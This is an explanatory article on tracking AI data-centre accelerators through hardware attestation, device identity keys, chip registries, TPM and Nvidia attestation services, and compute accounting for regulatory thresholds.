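# Tracking AI accelerators by hardware attestation: device identity, power and kernel logs, and the record of TPM and SGX

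## What is tracked, and what an accelerator would have to sign

Hardware attestation is a proposed way to track AI accelerators and so account for the computing that goes into the largest AI systems. An accelerator is a data-centre chip, such as an Nvidia Blackwell GPU, built for the matrix arithmetic of AI. An attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware, of what the device is and what firmware or software it runs, which someone can check remotely. Each accelerator would hold a secret key and use it to sign statements about its identity and state. A log would record its activity, and an auditor could later compare the log with what the owner declared.

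### Why anyone would count computing

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), the original version of the proposal, notes that developers train the largest models on hundreds or thousands of accelerators running together for weeks or months. Few organisations can get the buildings, power and hardware for projects on that scale. Data and algorithms are much harder to monitor because people can copy them so easily. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds that a handful of companies dominate the supply chain, and that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. Rules on those chips would therefore barely affect ordinary computing.

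Regulators want the count because some of their rules take effect at a given amount of training. Neither chip exporters nor the US Department of Commerce can reliably tell who holds a chip after export, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (Center for a New American Security, 2024). In one reported case, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Treaty designers want rival states to be able to show each other that they are keeping to a limit. More recently, the debate about deliberately slowing AI development has added another reason for tracking. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each AI company log all its computing, in GPU-hours, so that outsiders can check how much of it goes to making models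 more capable.

Computing power is only a proxy for capability, and a less reliable one over time, because better algorithms reduce the hardware needed each year to train a model with a given dangerous ability. Shavit also concedes that the scheme misses small training runs, and that once somebody has trained a model, others can copy it undetectably and run it on consumer hardware. The scheme can still track the training of the largest models, where new abilities have tended to appear first.

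The rules measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), each an addition or multiplication of two numbers stored with a fractional part. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and its developer then has to assess systemic risks and report serious incidents. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025. Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the new rules, lists California's frontier AI law, effective since January 2026, New York's RAISE Act, effective from January 2027, and annual independent audits in Illinois from 2028, while the federal bills have not yet become law.

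A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as training runs grow. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) describes a draft federal bill, written by the AI company Anthropic, that treats models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier systems. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that leading models now take roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, about a hundred times more, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

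Wherever the threshold is set, officials have to rely on developers to report which models cross it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, the US and the UK all use self-reported figures, and that none of them has an independent technical means of checking those figures or detecting undeclared runs. Attestation is one possible way to fill that gap.

### How hardware signs a statement about itself

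An airport's automatic passport gate uses the same cryptography. A biometric passport contains a small chip, on which the passport office stores the holder's photograph and personal data, along with a hash of each. A hash is a short number computed from a file. Changing one pixel of the photograph changes its hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The office signs the hashes with a secret key, and anybody can check the signature with the matching public key. The gate reads the photograph, recomputes its hash, compares it with the stored one and checks the signature, so it can detect a swapped photograph.

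The gate's operator still needs to know that the public key belongs to a real passport office. A national authority signs a certificate, a short statement that the key belongs to that office, and the operator checks the signature with the authority's public key, which was loaded beforehand. In a certificate chain like this one, each key is used to sign the certificate for the next, starting with a key that the checker accepts without further proof.

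A thief could still copy the whole file onto a blank chip. In passports that support the extra check, the gate therefore sends a nonce, a fresh random number, and the passport chip signs it with a secret key that never leaves the chip. A copy can't sign the nonce because it lacks the key, and replaying an earlier answer fails because the nonce has changed. The check's security depends on the root of trust, the small part of the chip that guards the key. Anyone who gets the key out, an attack called key extraction, can build clones that pass every gate.

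Each accelerator chip has its own device key, and the manufacturer signs a device certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip. When the chip receives a request with a nonce, it hashes its firmware and settings to produce its measurements, then signs them together with the nonce. This signed bundle is called a quote. Whoever checks the quote compares the measurements with reference values, the hashes that the manufacturer publishes for known-good firmware.

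The standard terms for the parties come from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published as RFC 9334. The attester produces evidence about itself. The verifier appraises that evidence against certificates, reference values and a policy, and the relying party acts on the verdict. For a tracked accelerator, these would be the chip, a checking service and a regulator. It matters a good deal who runs the checking service, because a regulator who sees only verdicts also has to trust whoever issued them.

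Two older technologies already apply these ideas on a large scale. The trusted platform module, or TPM, is a small security chip or firmware component in a computer that stores keys and signs a record of how the machine started up. As the machine boots, each piece of software measures the next one before launching it, and the TPM stores the measurements. Birkholz and colleagues point out that another component has to supply these values, so a TPM's signature is only as good as the software that supplies them.

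Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) is a processor feature that runs a program in an isolated area of memory and attests to exactly which program is running. SGX is one kind of trusted execution environment, which is meant to protect code and data even from the machine's owner. That makes it a closer precedent for tracking than the TPM, because in tracking the chip's owner is the one with a motive to cheat.

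### Four separate claims

A complete account of computing would need each accelerator to support four statements, which discussions of "chip tracking" often run together:

1. This chip is genuine.
2. It is in this place.
3. It runs this firmware.
4. It did this much work.

Attestation as manufacturers now sell it supports the claims about genuineness and firmware, which a device certificate and a set of measurements can establish. It does not show where a chip is or what work it is doing. The smuggled chips in Malaysia were presumably genuine and might have run approved firmware throughout, so they could have passed attestation while in the wrong country.

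A chip's location has to be measured from outside it. In the version CNAS describes, servers at known sites send the chip a signal and use its reply to calculate the farthest it could be from them.

The work an accelerator does is harder to track. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for power, floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses and traffic between chips. But Ansari considers them the weakest basis for metering against an adversary, because software can reach them through firmware interfaces and they were designed for debugging. He judges that on-chip metering built for governance still needs research and development.

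The claims also depend on one another. If a verifier knows exactly which firmware a chip runs, and that firmware counts operations correctly, the verifier can trust a signed count about as much as it trusts the firmware. Claims about work are usually supported this way. A firmware flaw or a stolen device key therefore makes the count unreliable, with nothing in the count to show it. Four sound claims about one chip also provide no information about another chip that never reports, so every version of the proposal needs a registry that lists all the tracked chips.

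### From inspections to sealed enclosures

Shavit's 2023 design recorded the models on a chip rather than how much work the chip did. At random moments, the firmware would briefly freeze the chip, hash the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a neural network) in its memory, and save the hash. The developer would keep a transcript of the training: the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights. Inspectors could then test whether the declared training led to the hashed weights. Shavit did not expect remote attestation to be enough on its own, because someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can undermine it. Inspectors would therefore also physically examine a random sample of chips.

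A log of power use and kernels (a kernel is one program launched on an accelerator, such as a single matrix multiplication) can show roughly how much work a chip did and perhaps what kind, but it can't tie the work to a particular model. The advantage is that this method doesn't require freezing the chips or re-running parts of old training to check a transcript.

In January 2024 two think tanks applied the idea to export controls. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip, which would stop the chip from working unless it had current firmware and, where required, a current operating licence. It estimated that the engineering would take leading firms 18 months to four years. RAND's working paper, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* by Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues (2024), examined two mechanisms for limiting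 what buyers can do with US-designed chips, and the attacks that might defeat them.

O'Gara and colleagues then brought hardware-security researchers into the discussion at a workshop in August 2024. Their report separates checking workloads from checking how chips connect into clusters, where they are, and whether they hold a licence. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes the most ambitious design. It would seal each accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that sits between the chip and the outside world. Breaking the enclosure would wipe the secret keys. The second processors could pool their records and certify, for instance, that a model took less than a stated amount of computing, without revealing the exact figure.

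Over two years, the proposals moved from recording what chips did towards controlling what they can do, and each step required hardware that nobody yet sells. Ansari's survey of 20 mechanisms finds that the ones a treaty would need most are also the least mature. Signed identity plus an activity log is appealing mainly because it is one of the more modest proposals.

### Who distrusts whom

How secure the signatures have to be depends on who might want to forge them. CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, and roughly the same division applies to tracking.

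A cloud company that rents out accelerators already records chip-hours, hardware types and power draw to bill its customers, and Ansari rates this sort of data as usable today. If the company is willing to be audited, signatures from the hardware would guard against mistakes and against a dishonest employee or customer, and nobody is likely to take a chip apart.

With an evasive buyer, the exporter and the chipmaker trust each other, but the buyer keeps the chips in a building that outsiders rarely enter. Shavit models such an owner as a "covert adversary", someone who will break the rules only if they can still appear to comply. A seal that shows damage is very useful against such an owner, even if it can't prevent the damage. Ansari argues that this is the right standard for governance hardware in general, by analogy with the seals and visits of nuclear inspectors.

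Between rival states, the chipmaker is also suspect. The certificate chain ends in the chipmaker's key, and one government may be able to compel the company, so the other has little reason to accept that key without further proof. Shavit raises the possibility that maker and owner collude on firmware with a hidden switch that turns the logging off. A chip could also be tampered with before it leaves the factory. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ways of checking a chip's integrity from design through fabrication and found that no single technique protects it sufficiently. In response to such problems, Petrie and colleagues propose a fully open-source design that every party can audit. They are confident that some variant can be built, though they expect early versions to compromise on security.

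### A fleet of 100,000 chips

Suppose an operator owns 100,000 accelerators, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second and a power draw of 700 watts. The chips average 40% of their peak speed, and an auditor observes them for 90 days. These are round figures assumed for illustration, though the peak speed matches the one Shavit uses for Nvidia's H100.

The natural unit of capacity is the chip-day, one accelerator available for 24 hours, or 86,400 seconds:

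- Work per chip-day: 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations.
- Capacity over the period: 100,000 × 90 = 9 million chip-days.
- Total work: about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations.

The accelerators alone would draw 70 megawatts. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the European threshold, would take about 290,000 chip-days, which is 3.2% of the fleet's capacity, or less than three days with every chip in use. A run of 10²⁶ would take nearly a third of the capacity, and one of 10²⁷ would not fit into the 90 days. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP by Shavit's figures, which is 0.1% of this fleet's capacity.

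Compute accounting means matching all of those chip-days to declared workloads, so that nothing large is left unexplained. Counting the days is easier than estimating how much computing the chips did in them. If the chips achieved 50% of their peak and the auditor assumed 40%, the fleet would have done about 7.8 × 10²⁵ more operations than the auditor estimated, enough for nearly eight training runs at the European threshold.

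## Giving each accelerator an identity and registering it

The example's total of 9 million chip-days is based on the assumption that the fleet really contains 100,000 chips, each reporting under its own identity. To check this, an auditor has to know how each chip got its key and certificate, and what happened to the chip afterwards.

### Where the secret comes from

A chip's identity starts as a random number, which the manufacturer usually writes into permanent memory during chip production, as Android's *Device Identifier Composition Engine* describes for phones. This memory is typically a bank of fuses, tiny links that a current can permanently blow. Code built into the chip reads the number every time the chip starts.

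Manufacturers can produce the number in several ways, which differ mainly in who gets to see it:

| Method | Who could see the secret | What a verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Factory equipment generates the number and injects it | The maker, its factory staff and anyone who breaks into their systems | That nobody kept a copy |
| The chip generates the number itself and stores it in its fuses | Nobody, if the design works as described | The chip's random-number generator, and the absence of a hidden way to read the fuses |
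| A physically unclonable function: a circuit derives the number from minute manufacturing differences each time the chip starts | Nobody, and the chip stores no copy while it is off | That the circuit gives the same number for years, hot or cold, and has no hidden output |

The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) allows the manufacturer or the owner to know the device's secret. For tracking, it is worse if the owner knows it, because the owner can then use software to sign anything. If the parties are rival states, it is nearly as bad for the manufacturer to have a copy.

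*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia burns a device identity key into the fuses of each H100 during silicon manufacturing, and that only one security processor on the chip can read it. The researchers pieced the design together from patents, driver code and intercepted messages, because Nvidia publishes little about it. Fuses protect the key once it is in the chip, but a regulator would have to inspect the production line to find out whether the factory kept a copy.

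### Deriving later keys from the first

Using the original secret for everyday signing would expose it to any flaw in the firmware. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a scheme from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, avoids this by giving the firmware a derived value instead. At each reset, the chip goes through four steps:

1. It hashes the first piece of firmware to run, and optionally some hardware settings.
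2. It mixes the hash with the device secret, using a function that nobody can feasibly reverse.
3. It locks the secret until the next reset and erases any traces from memory.
4. It starts the firmware and hands over the mixed value, called the compound device identifier (CDI).

In symbols, CDI = HMAC(UDS, H(FMC)), where UDS is the unique device secret, FMC is the first measured code, H is a hash function and HMAC is a hash that also takes a key. The specification also permits a plain hash of the two values joined, but this protects the secret less well.

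The firmware can then generate signing keys from the CDI. If an attacker replaces the firmware, its hash changes, so the CDI and the keys change, and the old certificates don't cover the new keys. A legitimate security patch has the same effect. A registry therefore has to list each chip under a key that survives updates, and treat the firmware-dependent keys as temporary.

Some makers can update the DICE engine itself, and such an update doesn't change the CDI, so a verifier has to trust the maker's update process. Flawed firmware can also leak its CDI, which may let an attacker impersonate the device even though the original secret is safe.

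The H100 follows a similar pattern. According to Gu and colleagues, the chip derives an attestation key from its fused secret and firmware measurements, and the permanent device key signs a certificate for that key. Nvidia names DICE as the scheme used in its BlueField-3 network processor. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes one certificate written into protected memory during production and others that the device generates at every boot.

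### How a TPM proves where a key is

A TPM's maker certifies its endorsement key, which identifies the TPM. A separate attestation key signs quotes. A valid endorsement certificate sent with a quote does not prove that the quote came from a TPM, because the certificate does not cover the attestation key, which a cheat could have generated in ordinary software.

Signing a nonce with the endorsement key would be the obvious test. But every current TPM must have an endorsement key that can only decrypt, and only some have one that can sign, according to *Endorsement Keys are (Generally) Decrypt-Only*, part of a TPM tutorial. The certificate authority therefore sends an encrypted challenge, in an exchange that Google's *Credential Activation* explains as proof that both keys are in one TPM. *EK Based Key Attestation with TPM Firmware Version*, a Trusted Computing Group document, sets out the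 sequence, and *TPM2_MakeCredential()* gives the contents of the challenge:

1. The computer sends the authority its endorsement certificate and the public half of its attestation key.
2. The authority picks a small random secret. It encrypts the secret, along with the attestation key's name (a hash of its public properties), so that only the endorsement key can decrypt them.
3. The TPM decrypts the message and releases the secret only if it holds a key with that name.
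4. The computer sends the secret back, and the authority issues a certificate for the attestation key.

A cheat who has a real TPM but made the attestation key in software fails at the third step, because the TPM holds no key with that name. A cheat with a certificate copied from someone else's TPM can't decrypt the message. The exchange assumes that the endorsement key is still secret. Anyone who has extracted it, or worked it out because of flawed key generation, can decrypt the message on a laptop and pass.

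The authority learns which endorsement key goes with which attestation key. Anonymous attestation hides that link to protect users, but a registry of accelerators needs it. Office networks already have a small precedent for such a registry. One option in Microsoft's *Key Attestation* is for an administrator to keep a list of approved endorsement keys and check each TPM against it.

The company that builds the computer can add its own certificate to the TPM maker's. In Keylime's *IDevID and IAK*, the TPM generates further keys at the computer maker's factory, and the computer maker's certificate authority certifies them after checking that they are inside the TPM. Nvidia (2026) does this for its switch trays, which connect GPUs within a rack. The TPM maker certifies the endorsement key and Nvidia certifies the attestation key, so an outsider can compare the two companies' records.

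### Nvidia's certificates, and other makers

An H100's chain has five certificates. The GPU supplies two, one for its attestation key and one for its device identity key, and the driver supplies the provisioner, model and root certificates. Gu and colleagues found that the verifier replaces the root with its own copy, so a corrupted driver can't substitute a false root. The verifier also checks with an Nvidia server whether Nvidia has revoked any certificate in the chain.

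For its switch trays, Nvidia keeps a root authority, an intermediate one at headquarters, and issuing authorities tied to particular manufacturing facilities. If thieves broke into one facility, Nvidia could revoke only that facility's authority. Nvidia's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* lists four issuing certificates for the Vera Rubin generation of trays, numbered 01, 02, 10 and 17. A registry operator would want to know whether the missing numbers are unused or belong to authorities that also sign devices.

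Engineers from AMD, Google, Nvidia and Broadcom contributed to an unfinished draft from the Open Compute Project, a group that publishes shared data-centre designs. The draft would let a buyer issue a second certificate for a device, under the buyer's own root. The device would sign the certificate request and a nonce with an already certified key. This does the same job as the TPM's encrypted challenge, but more simply, because the device's key can sign. The draft covers devices in general and doesn't establish how any AMD or Google accelerator gets its key. No Huawei engineer is named as a contributor. Before admitting chips from any of these companies, a registry would need to know who sees the secret, which authorities sign, and how to check for revocation.

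### What the registry records

An entry needs the hash of the chip's permanent public key, its certificate, the model, the package's serial number, and the dies inside (a die is a single piece of processed silicon). It also needs the current owner, the site and server, a status such as "active" or "under repair", and a dated history. Seven kinds of event change it:

| Event | Who reports it | What changes |
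|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Foundry and chipmaker | A provisional entry opens for the die |
| Packaging | Packaging firm | The dies join one package; failed units become "scrapped" |
| Sale | Seller and buyer | Owner and destination; status becomes "in transit" |
| Installation | Owner, with a fresh quote from the chip | Site and server; status becomes "active" |
| Repair | Owner and repairer | Board number, and sometimes the expected measurements |
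| Resale | Both owners | Owner and site; the history stays |
| Destruction | Recycler and a witness | The entry closes and the maker revokes the certificate |

When a chip changes hands, both parties should report the transfer. Otherwise an owner could report returning a chip to the maker but keep using it.

The registry should record repairs as a separate event because they can cause a chip to fail attestation even if nobody has tampered with it. Nvidia can permanently disable a faulty memory channel on its Hopper GPUs by blowing fuses. This changes the chip's measurements, and Nvidia warns in an advisory that attestation may then fail with drivers older than r550.127.05. Without a repair record, an auditor couldn't tell such a failure from tampering.

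### Balancing the books

Suppose one maker's production run supplied the example fleet. The auditor starts with every device certificate issued and follows the chips forward:

| Starting count | Accounted for | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 103,500 certificates issued | 102,400 good packages; 1,000 scrapped at the factory | 100 |
| 102,400 good packages | 102,000 shipped; 380 in the maker's stock | 20 |
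| 102,000 shipped | 101,150 enrolled; 600 sealed spares | 250 |
| 101,150 enrolled | 99,960 answering; 900 returned; 250 scrapped | 40 |
| 900 returned | 870 received by the maker | 30 |
| 250 scrapped | 235 destroyed before a witness | 15 |

The 100 surplus certificates might come from clerical errors, chips taken out of the factory unrecorded, or keys that somebody made in software and had certified. The 20 missing packages suggest a stock-taking mistake or theft. The 250 chips that shipped but never enrolled are the most worrying because smuggling would produce this gap, although a late delivery would look the same until it arrived. The 40 chips that are not reporting may have broken down or been removed. The last two gaps could come from parcels in transit and careless recycling, or from chips that the owner wrote off and kept.

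In the worst case, all 455 are working accelerators in the wrong hands. Over 90 days they could do about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations, more than four times what it took to train GPT-3 but only a seventh of the European threshold. It would take about 3,200 chips to reach that threshold in 90 days. A regulator concerned only with the largest training runs could therefore tolerate gaps of this size in one fleet, unless the same buyer was collecting missing chips from several fleets.

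### Packages, replacement boards and older chips

Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs join two dies in one package, so one party might count 200,000 units where another counts 100,000. Counting keys can also mislead. According to Nvidia's *Switch System Attestation View*, a switch tray for the GB200 system contains five components with separate external roots of trust, plus a TPM, so one tray has six identities. The registry should count packages and list the dies and keys under each. Latency fingerprints, which are small timing differences peculiar to a die, might help confirm that a package still contains the dies on record.

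Each registry entry has to follow a chip's permanent key. When a board fails under warranty, the owner usually wants a working replacement the same day. If the registry tracked servers or boards, the new chip would inherit the old chip's entry, and the old chip could be repaired and resold without an entry. With entries tied to keys, the replacement gets its own entry, and the old chip's entry stays open until the maker resells or destroys that chip.

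Chips sold before enrolment began are harder to register. Makers could list what they sold and to whom, but those lists won't include second-hand buyers or smugglers. According to an Nvidia page, the on-die root of trust and measured boot date from the Hopper generation, so owners of Hopper chips could enrol them remotely. For most older chips, a registry would have to rely on serial numbers and site visits.

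Waiting for the old stock to become obsolete would take years. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that a generation of accelerators stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor's launch. They add one to four years for putting new security hardware into the leading designs, so chips with that hardware would displace the rest in 3.7 to 7.9 years. The estimate assumes that installed computing power keeps growing at its recent pace, and slower growth would lengthen the wait. A registry built on the keys already in Hopper chips avoids the redesign but still needs a way to handle older chips.

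### Forged, duplicated and missing identities

A thief who controls one of the maker's issuing authorities can certify keys made in software. In the example, smugglers could divert 250 chips on the way to the data centre and enrol 250 forged identities in their place, and the third row of the table would still balance. The registry can catch this by comparing keys one by one with the maker's shipping list, unless an insider has also altered that list.

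If the authority had certified 40,000 chips in the fleet, revoking it would invalidate all their certificates at once, though nearly all the chips would be genuine. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists a milder option in the company's verification software, which is a warning for certificates that are on hold.

A regulator could issue the second certificate in the Open Compute Project draft at enrolment and rely on it from then on, so a later theft of the maker's signing key wouldn't affect chips already in the registry. The draft also describes keys that depend on a second random number, programmed into the device when it arrives, which someone who copied the factory secret would lack. The draft was written with the data-centre operator in mind, but in tracking the operator is a suspect, so an inspector would have to supervise the programming. Hardware support varies even within Nvidia's range. BlueField-3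 has spare slots for customers' certificates, while the external roots of trust in the switch trays accept only certificates under Nvidia's own root (2026).

Duplicated identities are harder to notice. With properly random 256-bit secrets, the chance that any two of 100 million chips share one is less than 1 in 10⁶⁰, so a repeated key means a factory fault or a copy. An issuing authority can refuse to certify the same public key twice, but this doesn't stop somebody from extracting a chip's key after enrolment, moving the chip elsewhere and leaving a computer to answer the registry's requests with the key. The registry would still receive one correct answer per request, so only a check of the physical chip would reveal the swap.

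An unregistered chip causes no error. An H100 outside its confidential-computing mode does ordinary work without being asked for an attestation quote. Comparing certificates with enrolments may reveal an unregistered chip that has a certificate, but to find chips that never received one, the auditor has to estimate production from the materials used. Suppose the foundry processed 2,000 wafers for the example run, with room for 60 dies on each wafer and one die in each package. The 103,500 certified chips then imply that 86.25% of the dies worked. If the true figure was one percentage point higher, the foundry made 1,200 more good chips than the registry lists, which is over twice the total of all the gaps in the table.

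## Checking a chip's state and location from afar

Matching certificates to shipping lists shows that a chip was entered in the registry. Its owner could move it to another country or load altered firmware the next day, and the certificates and lists would still match. To learn the chip's current state and location, an auditor has to query it repeatedly over a network that the owner controls.

### One exchange, step by step

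Checking the firmware of a single chip takes seven steps:

1. The verifier picks a nonce and sends it to the server that houses the chip.
2. Software on the server passes the nonce to the chip.
3. The chip collects its measurements, adds the nonce and signs the bundle with its attestation key.
4. The server sends back this quote and the chip's certificates.
5. The verifier follows the certificates up to a root key it already holds, and asks the maker whether it has revoked any of them.
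6. The verifier checks the signature on the quote and looks for its own nonce inside.
7. It compares the measurements with the maker's reference values and issues a verdict.

The revocation check needs its own nonce. Without one, after the maker revokes a stolen key's certificate, an owner who can intercept the verifier's traffic could replay an old reply from when the certificate was still good. Nvidia's verifier therefore reports whether the revocation reply contains the nonce it sent.

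A check can fail even when no one has cheated, for example because a certificate has expired or the verifier can't fetch the reference values for a particular driver. If 1% of the example fleet failed for such reasons each day, the auditor would have 1,000 failures to explain.

### Measured boot on a TPM

A server runs many pieces of software in sequence as it starts, and a TPM has very little memory. The TPM therefore keeps running totals in a small set of platform configuration registers (PCRs), usually 24 of them. Most start at zero when the machine powers on. Software can't write a value of its choice into these registers. It can only extend them, which means that the TPM joins a new measurement m to the old value and hashes the result:

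PCR_new = H(PCR_old ‖ m)

Here ‖ means joining two values end to end. After a register that began at zero has recorded three pieces of software with measurements m₁, m₂ and m₃, in that order, it contains H(H(H(0 ‖ m₁) ‖ m₂) ‖ m₃).

If the second piece is a tampered boot loader, the first piece has already recorded its measurement in the register before launching it. To hide the change, the boot loader would need a further measurement that returns the register to the expected value, and nobody knows a practical way to find one with a good hash function. Restarting the machine clears the register, but it also restarts the measuring.

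A verifier can't recover the software list from a single hash, so the computer also keeps a log of every measurement. The verifier repeats the extend operations from the log and compares the result with the value the TPM signed. The log needs no protection, because repeating the operations from an edited log would give a different value.

When a verifier requests a quote, the TPM signs a hash of the chosen registers together with the nonce, its firmware version, a clock reading and a count of resets. If two quotes show the same reset count, the machine probably didn't restart in between to run something else.

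Measured boot records software as it loads, so a program that an attacker takes over later keeps its good measurement. A server's TPM also usually covers the host's start-up software but not the firmware inside each accelerator, so the accelerator has to produce its own evidence of that firmware.

### Nvidia's version

Nvidia GPUs use the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard from the industry group DMTF that lets components inside a computer authenticate one another. The driver and the GPU first agree on a protocol version and algorithms. The driver then requests the GPU's certificates. Next, it sends the nonce in a request for the GPU's measurements. The GPU returns a numbered list of measurements and signs the list together with that request.

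Nvidia's *Command Reference* describes two verifiers for attestation evidence, a local one (the default) and a remote one. The local verifier runs on the customer's own computer. This suits a customer checking whether a cloud provider has supplied a genuine GPU, but it is useless to a regulator, because the owner could alter the verifier to approve everything. The remote option sends the evidence to the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), which Nvidia's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* recommends as the safest and simplest route.

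NRAS takes its reference values from Reference Integrity Manifests (RIMs), which are signed files of expected measurements. Nvidia generates one manifest with every build of the vBIOS, the firmware that starts the GPU, and a second manifest covers the driver. The service checks the signature and certificates on both files and confirms that they don't both define the same numbered measurement. It then compares the GPU's measurements with the expected ones.

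A regulator could also do the checking itself, because Nvidia's tool accepts evidence from a file. The regulator would issue the nonce, receive the quote and run the verifier on its own machine. It would not need Nvidia's verdict, but it would still need Nvidia's certificates, revocation list and reference values. A customer who also wants to check the processor may have to rely on a second company. In the scheme that Intel describes, Intel's service verifies the processor's protected area while NRAS verifies the GPU. Between rival states, having to trust two American companies may be a bigger obstacle than any cryptographic problem.

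### What the claims cover

NRAS reports its findings as a set of named claims. Version 3.0 of the published list has 31 for each GPU, and about half of them concern certificates and manifests. Sorted by what an auditor would want to know, the list looks like this:

| Question | What the claims provide |
|---|---|
| Is the answer fresh? | Whether the quote contains the right nonce |
| Is the chip genuine? | The signature check, certificate status, hardware model and a unique identifier |
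| Which firmware does it run? | Driver and vBIOS versions, and whether the measurements match Nvidia's |
| How is it configured? | Whether secure boot and debugging are on |
| What is it connected to? | Optionally, its links to NVSwitches, the chips that join GPUs together |
| Where is it? | Nothing |
| When did it last restart? | Nothing |
| How much work has it done? | Nothing |

The last row matters most for compute accounting because the list has no claim about power, energy, operations or kernels. If two GPUs run the same firmware, one that spent a month training a model and one that sat idle would produce the same claims, apart from their identifiers and nonces.

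The debugging claim is important because debugging facilities let engineers look inside a chip and change what it does. A cautious regulator would therefore reject any chip that has them switched on, even if it passes every other check. Nvidia's tool lets the relying party supply a policy file with such rules.

The list of claims has become less useful to an auditor in one respect. Version 1.0 of the remote service named the measurements that failed to match, which could help an auditor tell a repaired GPU from a tampered one, but version 3.0 lists only success or failure. Version 3.0 does separate expired certificates from revoked ones, which version 2.0 combined in a single true-or-false claim. One claim still confirms that the GPU belongs to the Ampere or Hopper generation, though Nvidia now attests newer chips, so the documentation is probably out of date.

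Papers are also out of date if they say that confidential computing, Nvidia's mode for hiding a customer's data from the machine's operator, is limited to one GPU. Nvidia added a mode for eight-GPU Hopper servers that leaves the links between the GPUs unencrypted, and it advertises encrypted links from Blackwell onwards. The optional NVSwitch claim and a command for attesting the switches themselves are part of the same effort to support several GPUs. This support matters less for tracking, because Nvidia's fleet-monitoring software can perform attestation on Blackwell and newer GPUs without confidential-computing mode. A chip can therefore prove which firmware it is running while doing ordinary work.

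### Fleet Intelligence

That software, Fleet Intelligence, is the closest thing to a deployed tracking system. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as an optional way for data-centre owners to monitor their equipment, and said its GPUs "do not have hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". Nvidia (2026) made it generally available in May, free of charge. It has since gained a regulatory purpose, because Nvidia now requires "neocloud" providers (companies that specialise in renting out accelerators) outside the United States to use it.

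A small open-source program called an agent runs on each server and streams readings to Nvidia's cloud service. Once a day, or whenever the customer asks, the agent also obtains signed measurements from the GPU and sends them to NRAS, which returns a pass or a fail. Nvidia's *Inventory* shows the result on a status page for each machine.

Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. That is about the size of the example fleet, and less than the "hundreds of thousands" of GPUs that Nvidia runs in its own cloud. The figure doesn't show how many of those GPUs sign anything, because Fleet Intelligence monitors Hopper GPUs but attests only Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

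Hopper chips do have device keys. The likely reason for their exclusion is that they produce attestation only in confidential-computing mode, and the agent's attestation is for systems outside that mode. If so, a registry would have to get owners to switch modes before it could enrol their Hopper chips remotely.

The agent's readings vary a good deal in how far an outsider can trust them:

| Data | Where it comes from | Does the GPU sign it? |
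|---|---|---|
| Firmware measurements and nonce | The GPU | Yes, on Blackwell and Vera Rubin |
| Power, energy, temperature and utilisation | The GPU, through the driver and management software | No signature documented |
| Serial number, public internet address and time of last restart | Software on the host | No signature documented |
| Compute zone, a label for the site | The operator | No; the operator chooses it |

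Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* explains every reading in terms of maintenance, such as finding overheated chips or planning capacity, and doesn't describe the device signing any of them. Unsigned readings are reasonable for maintenance, since a customer has no motive to deceive its own dashboard, but they become a serious weakness once Nvidia or a regulator uses the same dashboard to check the customer.

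A power reading passes through the driver, Nvidia's management library and its data-centre manager before it reaches the agent. The agent then exports its data from a database on the server's own disk, according to the documentation for Nvidia's *fleet-intelligence-agent* (2026). An owner with administrator rights could change the number at any of these points. The agent logs in with a token that identifies the customer's account, and an encrypted connection protects the data on its way to Nvidia, but neither stops an owner from altering a reading before it is sent. The open-source code helps customers see what the agent collects, but it would also help a cheat write a substitute that sends plausible numbers.

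The operator can avoid scrutiny without falsifying anything. Nvidia's *Usage* guide gives the commands for stopping the agent, switching off individual components and unenrolling a machine. A registry that relied on Fleet Intelligence would need a rule for chips that stop reporting, such as inspecting any chip that misses a reporting deadline.

A TPM in the host could let a verifier check whether the server had started with approved versions of the operating system and the agent, if the TPM's quote covered both. The readings would then be as trustworthy as that software and the layers beneath it. This would be an improvement, but a signature from the GPU would be stronger evidence.

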